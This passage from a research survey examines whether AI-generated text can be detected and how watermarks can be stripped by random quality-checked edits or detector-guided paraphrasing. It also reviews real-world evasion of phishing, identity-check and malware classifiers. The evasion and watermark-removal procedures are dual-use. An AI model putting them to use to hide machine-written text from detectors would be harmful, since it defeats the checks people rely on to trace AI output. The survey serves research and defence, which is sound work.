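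Later evidence counts against that premise for ordinary machine text. Step 2 also implies that $V$ is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors on several kinds of writing and found that the best one made almost no errors of either type, so $V$ must have been close to 1 on that material. Better models needn't be harder to detect, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable rather than to write like a random person.

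*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberate disguise, in which a language model rewrites a text while a detector guides its choice of words. Simple paraphrasing made the text easier for two detectors to catch, which contradicts the assumption that any paraphrase reduces $V$. Guided paraphrasing cut detection at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 88% across a range of detectors. This shows that those detectors are vulnerable, but not that $V$ is small, because a better detector might still find a difference.

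### More text from the same source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The bound applies to the detector's whole input, which may be one short text or a hundred posts from the same account. Unless $V$ is zero, the distance between two collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

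In the example with giveaways, a detector that sees ten texts from one source has to guess only if none of the texts in either collection contains one. The area under the curve is then

$$1-\frac{(0.8^{10})^2}{2}\approx 0.994.$$

That case is favourable because a single giveaway is enough to identify the kind of text. If the two kinds instead differ only in one habit, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, the distance $V$ is again 0.2. But one text then gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, ten give about 0.81, and it takes around a hundred to reach 0.998. For weak differences, the number of texts needed grows roughly with $1/V^2$, so a tenth of the distance requires about a hundred times as many.

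The reply applies better to a platform looking for automated accounts than to a teacher with one essay. A long essay offers more evidence than a short one, but its sentences aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate texts. The detector also has to know that the texts share a source, and an attacker can make this harder to establish by spreading them over many accounts or mixing them with human writing.

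The two results are compatible. The bound limits what a detector can do with a given amount of text, and the reply shows how that limit rises with more text.

### Removing a watermark by random changes

A watermark deliberately makes generated text different from human writing, so a high natural resemblance between the two doesn't defeat it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attacker can nevertheless remove any watermark without much loss of quality. The argument has one requirement for the watermark and two assumptions about the attacker:

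- **Few false alarms:** The detector rarely flags a good text written without knowledge of the secret key.
- **Quality check:** The attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original prompt.
- **Random changes:** The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and a reasonable number of them can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

The attacker starts with the watermarked text, proposes a random change, keeps it if the result passes the quality check, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers and no longer depends on the starting text. The watermark key influenced only the starting text, so the detector rarely flags the final text. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector, and can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text.

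In the earlier example of a watermark that favours a secret half of the vocabulary, about 88 random word replacements were enough to remove the mark. This attack needs about 116, because it picks positions at random and sometimes replaces the same word again. Reducing the excess of words from the secret half to a tenth of its original size takes about 460 accepted changes, or about 2,300 proposals if one in five passes the quality check.

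Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three published text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They defend the quality check by arguing that judging an answer is generally easier than writing one. This is plausible for a short essay, but less so for a long program that the attacker doesn't understand. Small errors also accumulate. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of doing damage that the check misses, and later changes don't repair it, 460 changes have only about a 1% chance of doing no damage.

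The assumption about random changes can also fail. For example, a watermark could be in a story's plot rather than its wording. An attacker who replaces a few words at a time can't turn a shipwreck into a wedding, because the versions in between make no sense and fail the quality check. The attacker would need changes large enough to replace one coherent plot with another in a single step.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held as well as the argument requires. After hundreds of edits, every altered text still had recognisable traces of its original. The automatic quality checks were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but its success rate fell to 10% when people also had to judge the text's quality acceptable.

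The 26% is more informative than the traces because an attacker only has to erase enough of the original to fall below the detector's threshold. In the toy example, that takes a quarter as many changes as removing nine tenths of the excess. These results are evidence against this particular random process as a practical attack, but they don't show that watermarks are secure. An attacker can also rewrite the whole text at once, and the guided paraphrasing attack of Cheng and colleagues worked against watermark detectors as well.

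## How attackers behave in practice

Researchers or computer programs played the attacker in nearly all of these experiments. Real fraudsters and malware authors don't publish their methods, so evidence about them comes mostly from companies that catch some of their attempts. This evidence suggests they use crude tricks, and researchers disagree about what that implies.

### A month of phishing pages

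A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to get visitors to type in passwords or card numbers. Some detectors compare each page's appearance with that of popular brands' real sites. A page that looks like PayPal's but doesn't belong to PayPal is probably fake.

At a seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, several people from industry told researchers that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, tried to find out whether this was true. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector that it had in operation, and narrowed the data down in three steps:

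1. The company supplied the pages from July 2022 that its detector was unsure about. These pages lay close to the decision boundary, so experts had to check them by hand.
2. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The detector was unsure about them because they were new, which doesn't require an attacker to have disguised them.
3. From the remaining pages, the researchers examined a small subset and identified 100 as adversarial.

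The researchers report about 9,000 uncertain pages in their slides, while Vassilev and colleagues report 4,600. The two figures may count different things, but the 100 selected pages are a small fraction of either total.

None of the 100 pages appeared to need any mathematics. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, such as the logo of the company they were imitating. Apruzzese and colleagues note that these techniques are decades old and still work against a modern detector. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the attackers "do not employ optimization-based attacks". Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious, answering "we cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

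Their caution is justified, mainly because of how the sample was drawn. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector, possibly the same one, that blocks pages closely resembling a known brand, passes pages with little resemblance as harmless, and sends only the cases in between to an analyst. A page pushed well past the boundary, as in attacks that minimise the score within a budget, would never appear in such an analyst's queue.

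To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 evasive pages use simple tricks and 100 use optimisation. Analysts see one in ten of the simple pages, which tend to end up near the boundary, but only one in 100 of the optimised ones. On average, they would find 100 simple pages and one optimised page, and about 37% of the time they would find no optimised pages. Analysts could therefore get a sample like the real one even if one in 11 evasive pages were optimised.

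It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. Someone may have blurred a logo once and happened to evade the detector, or tested 50 versions against a copy of it. The blur may even come from careless copying. The sample covers only one company's detector in one month, so it provides no evidence about malware or spam.

### Whether the disguised pages still fool people

A phishing page that evades the detector still fails if visitors recognise it as fake. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested how well 470 people could spot phishing pages. Half of them judged legitimate and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages and two kinds of evasive page, some made in the laboratory and some drawn from 28 of the 100 real ones. The laboratory pages had all evaded a detector that normally caught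 98% of phishing.

| Phishing page | Share of judgements that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no disguise | 51% |
| Laboratory: extra images, visible password or new background | 50–56%, depending on the change |
| Laboratory: typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 explanations for pages with a replaced background, and only three mentioned the background as a reason for suspicion, even though replacing it changes a large part of the picture. Most people noticed a few wrong letters, which change very few pixels. For these attackers, the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the allowed set.

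The real evasive pages fooled people in 37% of judgements, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing, so the disguise may lose the attacker about a quarter of the victims. The attacker still gains if the detector would have blocked the undisguised page. The comparison is rough because the evasive pages weren't altered versions of the ordinary ones. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home.

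Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants what the study was about. Most of the evasive pages the company supplied were poorly made, but some of the better ones deceived almost everyone, including IT experts.

### Impostors at an identity check

The largest count of attempts comes from ID.me, a service that several US states used to check the identity of people applying for unemployment benefits. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when pandemic relief had made such fraud profitable. The applicants wore masks, held up pictures or videos of other people, or used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with machine learning).

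US federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used ID.me to verify fake driver's licences as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He allegedly wore various wigs to get past the face recognition.

These cases show that impostors attack face recognition in large numbers when there is money to be made, but not how often the attacks work. The 80,000 attempts are only those the service noticed, so the count leaves out any impostor who passed without raising suspicion. The wig case became public only because investigators found the fraud.

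Few of these methods resemble the attacks in the research literature. A mask or a video of someone else isn't a small change to the attacker's own face, so a norm bound doesn't describe it. Deepfakes rely on machine learning, but their makers use it to imitate a person and don't need to know anything about the classifier. Someone who presents a forged licence with their own photograph on it doesn't have to fool the face comparison, because the two faces match. The system's mistake is to accept the document.

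### Tests on commercial products

Researchers have also attacked products on the market, usually reporting the weakness to the manufacturer. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, collects such cases in a catalogue called ATLAS. Vassilev and colleagues list several of them:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported evading a deep-learning detector of the traffic between malware and its controllers.
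- It also reported evading a detector of the automatically generated web addresses that networks of infected computers use.
- Researchers found a way to get malware in general past the AI-based detector made by Cylance.

Vassilev and colleagues say that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. A safer claim is that nobody has reported any, since a successful attack on a malware detector triggers no alarm.

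In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) explain that the Cylance attack added text associated with trusted programs to malicious files. They call it a rediscovery of an attack Lowd and Meek described in 2005, which adds harmless words to spam to get it past filters. Attackers could study the product at leisure because the company sold it to home users. Raff and colleagues are generally sceptical about robust classifiers but consider them one of the few workable remedies in this case.

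Attacks have succeeded less often under realistic conditions than in the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite a realistic evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. They also discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to avoid face recognition. The patch worked much less well on models it was not designed for, and wearing it might attract a guard's attention.

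As with the printed glasses, a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 33%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. Such a demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but not how often an attack would work on the road.

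### The rest of the system

An attack that beats a classifier may still fail against the system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. Only a small share of malicious activity gets past all four layers, and evading them takes great effort.

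Facebook's system also doesn't answer the spammer immediately, and the spammer may not know which layer produced the answer. Researchers who count queries in the laboratory assume that every input gets a prompt verdict. If each answer took a day, an attack that needed 300 answers in sequence would take most of a year, and the classifier might have changed by then.

Even when a classifier responds quickly, the number of queries can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who loses money each day a campaign is delayed might prefer the third-placed team's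 approach.

Researchers rarely measure how much money and working time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none accounted for the attackers' working time.

### What simple attacks imply about the threat model

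Some researchers conclude that few real attackers fit the standard threat model. Raff and colleagues reviewed published "real-world" cases and found that most were academic exercises or disclosures to a manufacturer. They argue that an attacker with white-box access usually has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. A malware author can evade antivirus products with ready-made tools that scramble a program's contents.

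They also ask when a robust classifier would be worth having. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. In their model, every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors are equally costly, the robust classifier is better when

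$$z < A\,p.$$

If a classifier is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, replacing it with a robust one is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by less than 0.95 percentage points, before counting the expense of training. This assumes a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the robust classifier can lose almost nine points and still be worthwhile.

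*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar view of systems that detect intruders on a network. It argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of such a system or easily query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attacks. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for its claim that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients, so it adds no new observations of criminals.

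The opposing view is that attackers use the easiest method that works. If so, a blurred logo is evidence of a weak detector rather than of an attacker's limited skill. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes unsophisticated attacks as more likely than elaborate ones and "just as hard to defend against". *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, a study of the ready-made software that phishers use, found that phishers are keenly aware of the infrastructure deployed against them, which suggests that many of them could adapt.

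Attackers can also search without gradients, as in decision-based attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to decide which changes to try, but acknowledges that a real attacker might try changes at random and keep the best. This would be much the same procedure with less guidance, so a classifier isn't safe just because nobody computes its gradients.

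Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that most research concerns images, where there are few real adversaries. Malware detectors face many, but altered malware still has to work, which they suggest is a major reason researchers have concentrated on images. The literature may therefore be unrealistic about what attackers target, how much they change and what they know, but still be right that classifiers are easy to evade.

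The two views agree on much of how attackers behave now. Apruzzese and colleagues, who gave the sceptics their slogan, also say that a real attacker will choose the strategy that takes fewer resources, and that working detectors "(still) do not require gradients to be fooled". The views differ on what attackers would do if the simple tricks stopped working. Attackers might turn to optimisation, but they might also give up, choose another victim or find a way around the classifier.

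Whether attackers use optimisation depends partly on what it costs compared with what a successful attack earns. According to a comment quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster, the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, and optimisation is "not the expensive part". If that is right, AI systems that write software could make optimised attacks much cheaper without any advance in the mathematics, and attackers' past behaviour would not reliably predict future attacks.

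### Evidence that could settle it

The most informative test would be to make a detector resistant to cropping, masking and blurring, and then observe what gets through. If attackers use the easiest method that works, more elaborate disguises should appear once the simple ones fail, as long as the attack is still profitable. If few attackers are able or willing to optimise, the total number of evasions should fall and stay low. The test would have to cover every brand the company protects, because attackers of either kind could switch to imitating any brand left out.

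Successful evasions are hard to count because they are the cases least likely to be recorded. The detector raises no alarm, and the victim may never find out what went wrong. Neither a queue of uncertain inputs nor a database of reported incidents solves this problem.

Random audits would help detect evasion. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly have people carefully check a random sample of a classifier's decisions. If auditors checked 3,000 randomly chosen pages that a detector had passed and found no phishing, the company could be about 95% confident that phishing made up no more than 0.1% of the pages the detector passed. If the detector passes a million pages a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 phishing pages a day. An audit can therefore rule out widespread evasion much more easily than rare, valuable attacks, and it works only if the auditors aren't fooled too.

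The pages that an audit uncovers are not enough to establish how attackers made them. Even if every change to a page lowers the score, the attacker could have found those changes using gradients or by trial and error. Records of earlier queries might reveal trial and error, but not an attack prepared on a surrogate model. The best evidence of a surrogate would be the attackers' own software, which would show whether they had trained one. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after the fact.
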